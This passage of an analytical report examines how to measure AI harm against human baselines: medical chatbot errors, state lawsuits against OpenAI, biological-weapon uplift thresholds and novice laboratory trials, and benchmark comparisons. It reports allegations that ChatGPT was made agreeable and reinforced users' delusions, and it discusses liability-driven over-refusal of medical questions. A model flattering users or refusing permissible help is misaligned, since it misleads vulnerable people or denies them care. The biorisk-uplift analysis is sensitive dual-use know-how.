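The chatbot adds 50 errors overall. If twice as many people without care used it, it would prevent 100 errors overall, with no change in its accuracy. A chatbot with an error rate of 8% would help both people who lack care and people who skip visits, so better models could remove the conflict. The last row assumes the chatbot doesn't affect what happens at the appointment, although the Chinese experiment suggests it can.

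The kind of error also matters. If a chatbot needlessly tells someone to see a doctor when they were already going to, little changes. The danger for people with access to care is false reassurance. A more cautious chatbot would protect them from that, though it would also send more people to appointments they don't need. But advice to see a doctor is of little use to someone who can't afford to, even when it's correct. That person may need to know which symptoms are safe to watch at home, or where to find free care.

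### Lawsuits and counts of users in distress

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The suits allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abusing it by reinforcing their delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

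OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. The incidents may all predate August 2026, when the company introduced a version for teenagers, but the states say it is far from clear that ChatGPT is any less dangerous now.

If the allegations hold up in court, they will show that ChatGPT gave harmful replies to particular people, but not how often this happens or whether ChatGPT does more harm than good. Lawsuits follow only conversations that ended badly, so they leave out cases where, for example, ChatGPT persuaded someone to call a crisis line. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 22% of people who had used AI for health information said it helped them identify problems earlier, while 11% of recent users said it gave advice they believed was unsafe. Neither figure shows what would have happened without AI.

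In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which implies about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

If ChatGPT responded harmfully to just 1% of the users with signs of suicidal planning, 12,000 people a week would get a harmful reply. But the counts of users in distress don't show that ChatGPT caused their distress. Many people in such a large population would be in crisis anyway, and some turn to a chatbot because they are in crisis.

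Marecka and colleagues found that 2.3% of Symptomate's chatbot sessions and 2.5% of its questionnaire sessions included suicidal thoughts or intent. People evidently report such thoughts even on a form with fixed answers, so finding them in a chatbot's records doesn't mean that the conversation caused them. These rates aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because Symptomate's users were checking symptoms and the two companies counted different things. The rates also cover only what people reported during a session, not what happened to them afterward.

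A rising count would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that ChatGPT was harming more people, that more people in crisis were turning to it, or that OpenAI had become better at detecting distress. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to know what happened to similar people who used a different version or no chatbot at all.

### When the average is good but someone is wronged

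Even a reliable average would not show whether a chatbot wronged a particular person. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people in crisis would come to serious harm without a chatbot, and 80 would with it. The chatbot might have saved 20 people and harmed nobody, or saved 50 and harmed 30 who would otherwise have been safe. Both possibilities would produce the same result in a randomized trial.

If the chatbot did harm those 30 people, they have a valid complaint even though it helped the other 50. A doctor who treats most patients well can still be negligent toward one of them. Likewise, a company whose chatbot helps most users can still be negligent toward one of them if it could easily have prevented a dangerous reply and didn't.

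A chatbot can give reasonable advice based on what the user typed and still miss a rare disease, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that the company providing the chatbot did wrong. A conversation log can show whether the reply was reasonable. It is much weaker evidence of whether the reply changed what the person did, because that depends on what they would have done without the reply.

The states also claim that OpenAI misled people about how well it tests ChatGPT for safety. That claim could be true even if ChatGPT helps most of its users.

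Holding companies liable could also affect people who were never harmed. Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's tendency to be cautious about drugs and to favor tests to developers' fear of liability, though their experiment did not test that explanation. If lawsuits lead companies to make their chatbots refuse more medical questions, people who have a doctor can still ask the doctor, but people who don't would have to go back to guessing or searching the web.

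## Novices and experts in biological risk thresholds

When a user wants to make a biological weapon, an AI assistant does harm by helping them succeed, whereas in the cases so far success was good and the harm came from errors. AI often helps weaker workers more than stronger ones, which is a worry here because a tool that most helps the least skilled may let more people do serious damage.

AI companies define some safety thresholds by how skilled a person must already be to cause harm with a model's help. In two 2026 experiments with novices, AI greatly improved scores on written and computer-based biology tests, but it did not significantly change how many participants completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory.

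### When better performance does harm

*Uplift* is the improvement in what a person can do with AI over what the same person can do with other available means. To see how uplift becomes harm, divide the people who might attempt an attack into groups. For group $g$, let $n_g$ be the number of attempts without AI, $s_g$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D_g$ the damage if it does. With AI, the first two become $n'_g$ and $s'_g$. Then

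$$\text{added harm} = \sum_g D_g\,(n'_g s'_g - n_g s_g).$$

This formula counts successes, whereas the one at the start of the report counted errors over a fixed number of decisions. The number of attempts can vary here because some people may try only if an assistant makes the task look feasible.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that plausible but wrong answers may do more than refusals to stop a determined user from causing harm, since a refusal is easy to recognize and prompts the user to look elsewhere. But the same wrong answers would mislead a student or a vaccine researcher, and a company often can't tell who is asking.

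### How companies define the thresholds

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for helping people with little training and a higher one for helping with new kinds of weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its lower threshold in terms of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, latest revision effective July 8) applies its higher threshold to models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop new weapons.

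| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could then make | Baseline named in the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work itself | Highly dangerous new threats, or a regulated or new biological threat if no human is involved | None |
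| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | New weapons that could do harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework classifies people mainly by their resources. Its criterion is whether a model gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional harm.

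A "novice" in these policies is therefore someone like a science graduate, not a random member of the public. Anthropic's "well-resourced team" might have millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programs, but without a model's help it would need to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. A model might teach a science graduate established methods long before it could replace one of those specialists.

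The latest models fall between the two levels. In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching the threshold for non-novel weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as High in biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts that they deserve the Critical label but is not confident of this.

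The level determines what the company must do. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated High. If a model reaches Critical in biology, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic commits to a set of protections called ASL-3 at both of its thresholds, whatever its competitors do. These include software that blocks dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. At the higher threshold, Anthropic extends the protections to more kinds of use.

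The definitions keep changing. Anthropic used to have a single threshold, which was worded much like today's lower one but also covered nuclear and radiological weapons. In March 2025 it added a threshold for help to moderately resourced state programs, and in May 2026 it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI is rewriting its framework too, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still has separate tests for High and Critical biological capability.

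Neither company has a threshold specifically for a skilled person working on a known weapon. Someone just short of the necessary skill may gain more from a good adviser than a complete beginner does, even if a fully skilled person needs little help. A model could therefore increase the danger from these people while it is still of little use to novices. OpenAI's wording, "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", might cover them if "basic" is a minimum, but the company could miss the added danger if it tests only beginners.

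### A trial with 153 novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with this kind of laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that model parts of producing a virus. They had safety training and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions on how to do the tasks.

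The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help if those safeguards failed. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had access to AI.

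The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

That interval is too wide to show that AI made no difference. If 6.6% of people succeed with the internet alone, the interval's upper limit corresponds to about 17% succeeding with AI. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

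The secondary results mostly favor AI:

- **Growing cells.** In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3% in the other group (p = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days earlier. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025), but leaving out those who dropped out weakens the protection that random assignment gives.
- **A typical task.** After seeing the results, the researchers pooled the tasks in a statistical model. It suggests that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For completing the core tasks, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).
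- **Partial progress.** A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. For each task, the estimated probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%.

The trial can't show how much partial progress would matter if people had more time. Someone who gets further in eight weeks may finish in sixteen, or AI may mainly help with the early steps and leave people stuck at the same hard one.

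To make a safety decision, a company needs to know how large the effect could plausibly be, which a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show. The pooled estimate is more useful because it indicates that an increase of more than 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely. But it applies only to people like the study's participants using mid-2025 models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

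### Novices on written and computer-based tests

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices only had to answer questions or write code. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, either with several AI models or with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for some tasks. After the researchers adjusted for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with AI.

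The adjusted accuracy rates differ by a factor of about 3.5, far more than Hong and colleagues found for a typical laboratory task. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had taken:

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts without AI |
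|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not given | 25.3% | 32.5% |

This doesn't show that AI turns a novice into an expert, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The study also didn't include experts using AI, the most important group for a threshold concerned with experts, so it can't show whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or improves the performance of both.

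The comparison also depends on very few people. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy took the written and multiple-choice tests, and switched between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and did the coding tasks. Most of the laboratory volunteers, by contrast, were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Because the two studies differ in their participants as well as their tasks, it is harder to say how much of the difference in results comes from doing the work by hand.

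Laboratory work probably explains part of it. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Novices may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. On one task that required detailed design, the models often made mistakes, and people with AI requested the right materials about as often as people without it.

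In both studies, people seem to have got less help from the models than they could have. On many of the written tests, a model working alone scored higher than novices who used AI, much as chatbots given a full medical scenario did better than members of the public who consulted them. In the laboratory, people who used AI more were not significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. Better training in how to use AI, or systems that need less direction, could therefore increase uplift even if the models' knowledge stayed the same.

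That knowledge has already grown. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for experts. The score counts only the questions the model answered, with some safeguards switched off. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk and co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues, found that the model scored about 3 points higher than the earlier GPT-6 Astra, with no distinct jump in its biological abilities.

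A higher score shows that the model knows more, but the 2025 trial gives no way to convert test scores into laboratory successes. OpenAI is also exploring tests that don't involve novices. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one that checks whether the model can invent new methods in computational biology, and another that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow it can carry out alone. Such tests are more relevant to the higher thresholds, where the model may replace a specialist or do the work itself.

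### How volunteers differ from people who seek harm

People who want to cause harm are self-selected, and no trial can recruit them. Hong and colleagues advertised at universities, on social media and at community events around Boston. They accepted only people who had little laboratory experience, could attend for eight weeks and agreed to follow the safety rules. They paid volunteers by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

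A person with a serious plan might do better than these volunteers, who could not study the topic outside their sessions, ask anyone for help or work as a team. A determined person could do all three for years, and might also have much more practice in getting useful answers from a model.

But such a person might also do worse. The trial provided a laboratory, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work and divided it into separate tasks. Someone acting in secret would have to arrange everything without attracting attention. Many people drawn to mass violence may lack the patience most of these volunteers showed, attending 37 of 39 sessions on average.

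These differences affect the success rate, but they could make the effect of AI either larger or smaller. A skilled team may gain little because it already knows most of what the model would tell it. A person with nobody to ask may gain a lot, as people without a doctor may gain more from a medical chatbot. Recruiting an expert is also risky for someone planning an attack, because the expert could refuse or go to the police. A model that replaces the expert removes that risk, and a trial that measures only technical success can't detect this.

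AI might also change who attempts these tasks. Hong and colleagues found that a larger share of the AI group started them. All the participants had volunteered for a laboratory study, so the result is weak evidence of how many people would start with a harmful aim. Still, it is a reason not to assume that AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged.

### Why a few skilled users can matter most

Suppose that 1,000 novices and 10 skilled people attempt an attack. The numbers below are hypothetical, and every success does the same damage.

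| Group | Attempts | Chance of success without AI | Chance of success with AI | Additional expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.2 |
| Skilled people | 10 | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

AI triples the novices' chance of success and only doubles that of the skilled people, but the skilled people account for most of the added harm. If they could cause ten times as much damage per success as novices, they would account for about 96% of it. But if AI encouraged another 2,000 novices to try, the novices would add 0.8 expected successes instead of 0.2, more than the skilled group. Which group adds more harm therefore depends on numbers that nobody knows well, including how many people would try.

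A trial with 153 novices could not measure success rates as low as those in the table, because it would almost certainly record no successes in either group. Researchers therefore have to use easier tasks and judge how the results apply to a much harder goal.

Averaging across novices can also obscure a large effect on a few of them. If 95 of 100 novices will fail with or without AI, and the other five go from a 10% chance of success to 60%, the average rises only from 0.5% to 3%, which a small trial could easily miss. In the internet-only group of the laboratory trial, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The link was almost as strong in the AI group, though not statistically significant, so AI doesn't seem to have made ability much less important.

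A threshold for novices is still useful, because novices far outnumber experts and a model that helps them significantly has probably removed an important barrier. But a company that finds little effect on the average novice shouldn't conclude that the model adds little danger. It would also need to test the most capable novices, small teams, and people who already have some laboratory experience, with enough participants in each group to rule out a large effect. The laboratory trial found no sign that prior biology experience changed AI's effect on participants' success at growing cells, but it had excluded everyone with more than a little experience.

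### Whether to measure uplift over existing tools

The laboratory trial shows why a comparison is necessary. Four novices completed the core tasks with AI's help, but five people in the control group did so with only the internet. Without the control group, the first result would have sounded alarming. If a company counted everything a model can explain as added danger, it would restrict biology that any student can find in a textbook, and legitimate researchers would lose help for little gain in safety.

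The result of such a comparison depends heavily on what the control group can use. For one of their test sets, Zhang and colleagues gave participants a published paper central to the task. Those without AI scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference compatible with chance. The researchers think the paper left little for AI to add. But they had also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so this result is only suggestive.

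Comparing a new model with whatever is already available can hide a large cumulative increase in risk, because the baseline rises with each release. If each of six successive models raised the chance of success by 25% over the one before, no single increase would look large, but together they would nearly quadruple it. A fixed baseline prevents this. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 for its High threshold, and Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons.

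A fixed baseline doesn't measure what one company's decision would change. If a rival already offers the same help without safeguards, withholding a model may prevent little harm. Anthropic similarly argues that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. But if every company used this argument, each could point to the others and none would have to act. The fixed baseline is therefore better for deciding whether a capability is dangerous, while comparison with current alternatives is better for estimating how much a particular safeguard would achieve.

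A ratio can also exaggerate or understate the danger. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than raising a 10% chance to 15%. Neither company's threshold gives a number for how much help is "meaningful" or "significant", so two careful evaluators could look at the same trial and disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

An old baseline is also becoming hard to recreate. Hong and colleagues had to block the AI answers that search engines now include, and four people in the internet group still reported occasionally using AI to study. Researchers could repeat the laboratory tasks with current models and compare the results with those of the 2025 internet group. They would have to recruit similar people and give them the same amount of time, but some of the new volunteers would still have learned their biology from a chatbot.

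## Which human an AI system should be compared with

Whether an AI system is judged safe enough depends on what it is compared with. Thresholds for biological weapons compare a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021 or the models available in 2023. When the danger comes from mistakes, four baselines are common, and they can give opposite verdicts on the same tool: the average person, the person whose judgment the system replaces, the best human available, and a fixed standard that doesn't depend on what people would otherwise do.

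### Four baselines

In *Compare AI to Average Humans, Not the Best Human*, the usability specialist Jakob Nielsen argues that an AI system should pass if it scores higher on a task than the average of the people who normally do it. He rejects the demand that AI never make mistakes. He also rejects comparisons with the best experts, because there are far too few of them to serve everyone.

Nielsen's main example is driverless cars. He cites a study by the insurer Swiss Re in which Waymo's cars had 0.08 bodily injury claims per million miles, compared with 1.09 for human drivers. He applies this 93% reduction to road deaths and estimates that AI could save almost 40,000 American lives a year, though he accepts that deaths might not fall as much as injuries. The Waymo figure covers 39 million miles and so reflects only about three claims, which means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere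 from about 80% to 99%.

The average driver is the right baseline for this estimate because Nielsen imagines AI driving every car. Until that happens, the benefit depends on which drivers switch. Suppose reckless drivers cover a tenth of all miles and cause half of the injury claims. Waymo would then prevent about 49% of all claims by taking over their miles, but about 5% by taking over the same number of miles from other drivers.

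Nielsen also writes that AI only needs to outperform "the human you have available", which is closer to the person the AI replaces. He assumes that, across many cases, this human's performance will be average. That is true only if good and bad performers delegate equally often, and the studies of support agents, doctors and programmers show that they often don't.

Comparing an AI system with the best human makes sense when the system would replace that person, or when the user could easily have asked them. If a hospital plans to replace its most experienced radiologist with an AI system, it should compare the system with that radiologist. But a clinic that has no radiologist could miss out on a useful tool if the system had to meet the same standard there.

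A regulator can announce a fixed standard, such as a maximum error rate of 2%, in advance and test a system against it without knowing who will use the system. The standard also doesn't become easier to meet if human performance gets worse. But it can lead the regulator to reject a tool that would prevent many mistakes, or to approve one that makes more mistakes than the people it replaces.

### The break-even error rate

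The error-change formula gives an exact standard for the person actually replaced. If the assisted error rate is the same for every group, the total change in errors is zero when that rate equals

$$a^* = \frac{\sum_g N_g\, d_g\, u_g}{\sum_g N_g\, d_g}.$$

The break-even error rate, $a^*$, is the average unaided error rate, with each group weighted by the number of decisions it delegates. A tool prevents errors overall if its assisted error rate is below $a^*$ and adds them if its rate is above. If assisted error rates differ between groups, their average, calculated with the same weights, should be compared with $a^*$.

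In the earlier example, novices are wrong 20% of the time and experts 5%. In a workplace where novices delegate 400 decisions and experts 100, the break-even rate is (80 + 5) / 500 = 17%. In one where novices delegate 100 and experts 400, it is (20 + 20) / 500 = 8%. A tool with a 10% error rate would therefore reduce errors in the first workplace and increase them in the second.

| Baseline | Highest acceptable error rate | Verdict when novices delegate most (35 fewer errors) | Verdict when experts delegate most (10 more errors) |
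|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 12.5% | Pass | Pass |
| Person replaced | 17% or 8% | Pass | Fail |
| Best human | 5% | Fail | Fail |
| Fixed standard of 2% | 2% | Fail | Fail |

Comparing the AI system with the person it replaces is the only way to reach the right verdict in both workplaces. Any baseline that doesn't depend on who delegates leads to the same verdict in both, which is wrong for one of them.

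The break-even rate also has to reflect how much damage errors do. Experts often handle the most serious cases. In the favorable workplace, the tool prevents 40 errors among novices and adds 5 among experts. If an error in an expert's case does more than eight times as much damage as one in a novice's, the tool does net harm even though it reduces the number of errors.

### How the default changes what counts as harm

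Philosophers have a similar idea about harm to individuals. According to the counterfactual comparative account, an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula. They compare the outcome of the action taken with the outcome of a *default* action. If $U$ measures how well off the person is, the expected harm and benefit are

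$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\big], \qquad b = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;U_{\text{actual}} - U_{\text{default}})\big].$$

They prove that $b - h$ equals the average difference in outcomes between the two actions. As in the earlier example of people in crisis, a randomized trial can measure that difference but not the harm and benefit separately.

Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. A riskier treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Both leave 80 of 100 patients alive, compared with 50 without treatment, but the first saves 30 people and harms nobody, while the riskier one saves 40 and kills 10 who would have recovered without it.

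The conclusion also depends on the default. Richens and colleagues describe several versions of the example. The expected harm in the table follows from the same figures.

| What the doctor does | Default action | Expected harm per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the riskier treatment | No treatment | 10 deaths |
| Gives the riskier treatment, as guidelines require | The riskier treatment | None |
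| Gives no treatment, although guidelines require the milder one | The milder treatment | 30 deaths |

By this measure, a bystander who has no duty to treat the patient does no harm by not treating them, because the default for a bystander is to do nothing. Richens and colleagues offer no general rule for choosing the default. They regard the default as part of the question, just as asking whether a drug works means asking whether it works better than something else.

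How much harm a chatbot does by reassuring someone with chest pain depends on what the person would otherwise have done. It may have done no harm if they would have ignored the pain, but great harm if they would have called an ambulance. A claim about net harm therefore needs to compare the chatbot with what each person would really have chosen. A claim about negligence needs a standard of care, so a court might instead compare the chatbot's reply with the one a reasonably careful company's chatbot would have given. People who disagree about whether a chatbot is harmful may be using different comparisons.

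A trial can still set limits on the hidden harm. If the error rate is 17% without a tool and 10% with it, the tool reduces errors by a net 7 per 100 decisions. The possibilities range from correcting 7 wrong decisions and spoiling none to correcting all 17 and spoiling 10 that would have been right.

### When use spreads after approval

A tool can pass a fair test and later do harm without any change in its accuracy. Suppose a firm approves the assistant when novices delegate 80% of their decisions to it and experts delegate 20%, so it prevents 35 errors. If experts then start delegating 80% too, it prevents only 20. The assistant still passes because its error rate is below the break-even rate of 12.5%, but the wider use has added 15 errors.

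If the firm then gives the assistant to another department, where experts make 1,000 decisions and delegate 80% of them, it adds another 40 errors, bringing the total to 20 more than with no assistant. The firm could have avoided this by testing the effect on the new users separately, since a good average among existing users is weak evidence that adding more users would help.

An AI system's users and tasks can change quickly. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues analyzed records from Codex, an OpenAI agent originally designed for software development. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and it grew fastest among non-developers. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold.

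OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) reports that people use AI for tasks outside their usual occupation, and that some of these tasks become a regular part of their work. It isn't obvious whether this raises or lowers the break-even rate. An accountant who writes a program with Codex might otherwise have written a much worse one, asked a professional developer or done without. Codex could reduce errors compared with the accountant's own program but increase them compared with the developer's. If the accountant would have done without, their own error rate at programming is irrelevant, because there would have been no program.

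The products companies sell also influence who delegates. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) models a provider that offers several products to users who differ in how much they gain from delegating. Under certain conditions, the provider profits most by offering users who gain more an AI with greater autonomy and better tools to direct it. Users who gain little may delegate nothing. People can gain from delegation because they know how to direct the AI or because they are short of time, so those who gain most aren't necessarily the best at catching mistakes. A new price or a higher limit on what the AI may do alone could therefore change the break-even rate as much as a new model does.

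The unaided error rate can change too, as it may have among the Polish colonoscopy doctors. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a model in which people who delegate heavily lose skill, which makes AI look better by comparison and leads them to delegate even more.

### The professionals in GDPval

Many AI benchmarks report a human score, but the people who earned that score may be very different from those who will use the AI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests models on work such as preparing spreadsheets, presentations and legal documents. Professionals recruited from 44 occupations based the tasks on their own work. They needed at least four years of experience and a record of recognition and promotion, and had to pass an interview and a quiz. On average, they had 14 years of experience.

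Other professionals then compared the model's work with the human's, with neither labeled. In the original results, they rated the best model's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases. Models have improved greatly since then, but even a perfect score would show only how a model compares with successful professionals.

Comparing an AI system with experienced professionals is useful to a company deciding whether to replace such staff. It is less useful for predicting what happens when a small business owner with no accountant asks AI to prepare a budget. For that owner, a budget worse than an accountant's could still be much better than what they would have had otherwise.

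The comparison also depends on the mix of tasks. The public part of GDPval has five tasks from each occupation, regardless of which tasks people actually delegate. The models did best on tasks that took professionals less than two hours, and did worse as tasks got longer. In the hypothetical example below, the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's on 60% of short tasks and 35% of long ones. It is at least as good as a likely user's on 80% of short tasks and 65% of long ones.

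| Tasks that people delegate | AI at least as good as a professional | AI at least as good as a likely user |
|---|---|---|
| Half short, half long | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| 80% short | 55% | 77% |
| 80% long | 40% | 68% |

The same model can appear slightly worse than humans or much better, depending on the tasks and the people it is compared with. Reweighting real results to account for these differences would require testing likely users, because nobody can calculate their performance from the professionals' scores.

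Users also give AI less information than the benchmark's instructions contain. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the instructions to 42% of their original length on average, OpenAI's GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. A person doing the same job might already know which figures the boss wants. The original instructions include this information, so results on them may overstate how well the AI would do when a user types a quick request.

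Even a correctly weighted win rate doesn't measure how often a model makes errors, because the model can lose to a professional over ugly slides or win despite a serious mistake. Reviewers judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The researchers did not report how often the professionals' own work was catastrophic, so the results can't show whether replacing them would make such mistakes more or less common.

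GDPval's estimates of time saved also assume an expert user. In one calculation, a professional asks the model once, spends an average of 109 minutes reviewing the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. With GPT-5, this makes the professional about 1.12 times as fast. A less skilled user who skipped the review might save much more time, but would accept errors that the professional would have caught.

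Better benchmark scores don't reliably predict where people will delegate. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), a study of how businesses use its most capable models, found that departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use faster. But the correlation was only 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, a correlation of that size could have arisen by chance.

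Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that a benchmark should concentrate on fields where the most advanced models will have the greatest impact, such as chip design and cybersecurity, rather than try to represent the whole economy. The best model scores only 12% on their tasks. Their approach is useful for tracking the limits of AI, but it would be a poor guide to how AI affects everyday decisions.

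### The best expert attempt in TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments in AI research, using the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, after several paid hours of reading about the subject.

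Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same results as the expert baseline with less than half the experimental computing time, making it 2.3 times as efficient (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average over six attempts per task against the best expert attempt. It is even stricter than a comparison with the best human available, because a laboratory can't know in advance which expert will have the best attempt. The model's advantage over a typical expert would presumably be larger.

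But the advantage could also shrink on the research that people delegate. Jaffe and Sherburn found that results often differed between tasks by a factor of ten or more, so a different mix of tasks could change the average a lot. Every task also had a clear score that the researcher could check quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the earlier Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the baseline, though the fall was not statistically significant. The experts had been able to see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how well the model would compare with experts who could not see theirs.

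### What to report about a human baseline

Readers can adjust a comparison for different users only if they know who the humans were and how they worked. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports of 101 benchmarks that test how well models understand images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit. A human score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing whether people had ten seconds or ten minutes per question.

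*Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) advises researchers to specify which human population they use as a reference, since most participants in psychology studies come from rich Western countries. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the test conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. Developers should justify a baseline that isn't the average, such as TasteVal's best attempt. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why and give another point of comparison.

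Following this guidance would make clear whether a benchmark used experts or novices. To estimate net harm, developers would also have to report results separately for each kind of task and person, because others can't apply their own weights to a single average score for humans.

### Designing AI for the decisions people hand over

If users choose which decisions to delegate, the most accurate AI system may not be the most useful. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) models a person and an AI that each know things the other doesn't. The person sorts decisions into categories, delegates the categories where the AI does better on average, and doesn't review the AI's choices.

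One of their examples is an assistant that books flights. Its designer discovers that people never use it for business trips, which depend on company rules that it doesn't know. The designer should then improve it for personal trips, even if that makes it worse at business travel.

A numerical version shows how large the difference can be. Half of all trips are personal and half are business. A person should pay at most \$100 for a personal trip when fares are low and \$200 when they are high, and fares are low half the time. The most a person should pay for a business trip is always \$300. The traveler knows the type of trip but not whether fares are high or low, while the AI knows the fares but not the type of trip. The penalty for a wrong price is the square of the error, as in the researchers' model.

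| | Average penalty, personal trips | Average penalty, business trips | What the traveler delegates | Average penalty for the traveler's final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler alone (\$150 personal, \$300 business) | 2,500 | 0 | Nothing | 1,250 |
| AI most accurate across all trips (\$200 or \$250) | 6,250 | 6,250 | Nothing | 1,250 |
| AI designed for personal trips (\$100 or \$200) | 0 | 25,000 | Personal trips | 0 |

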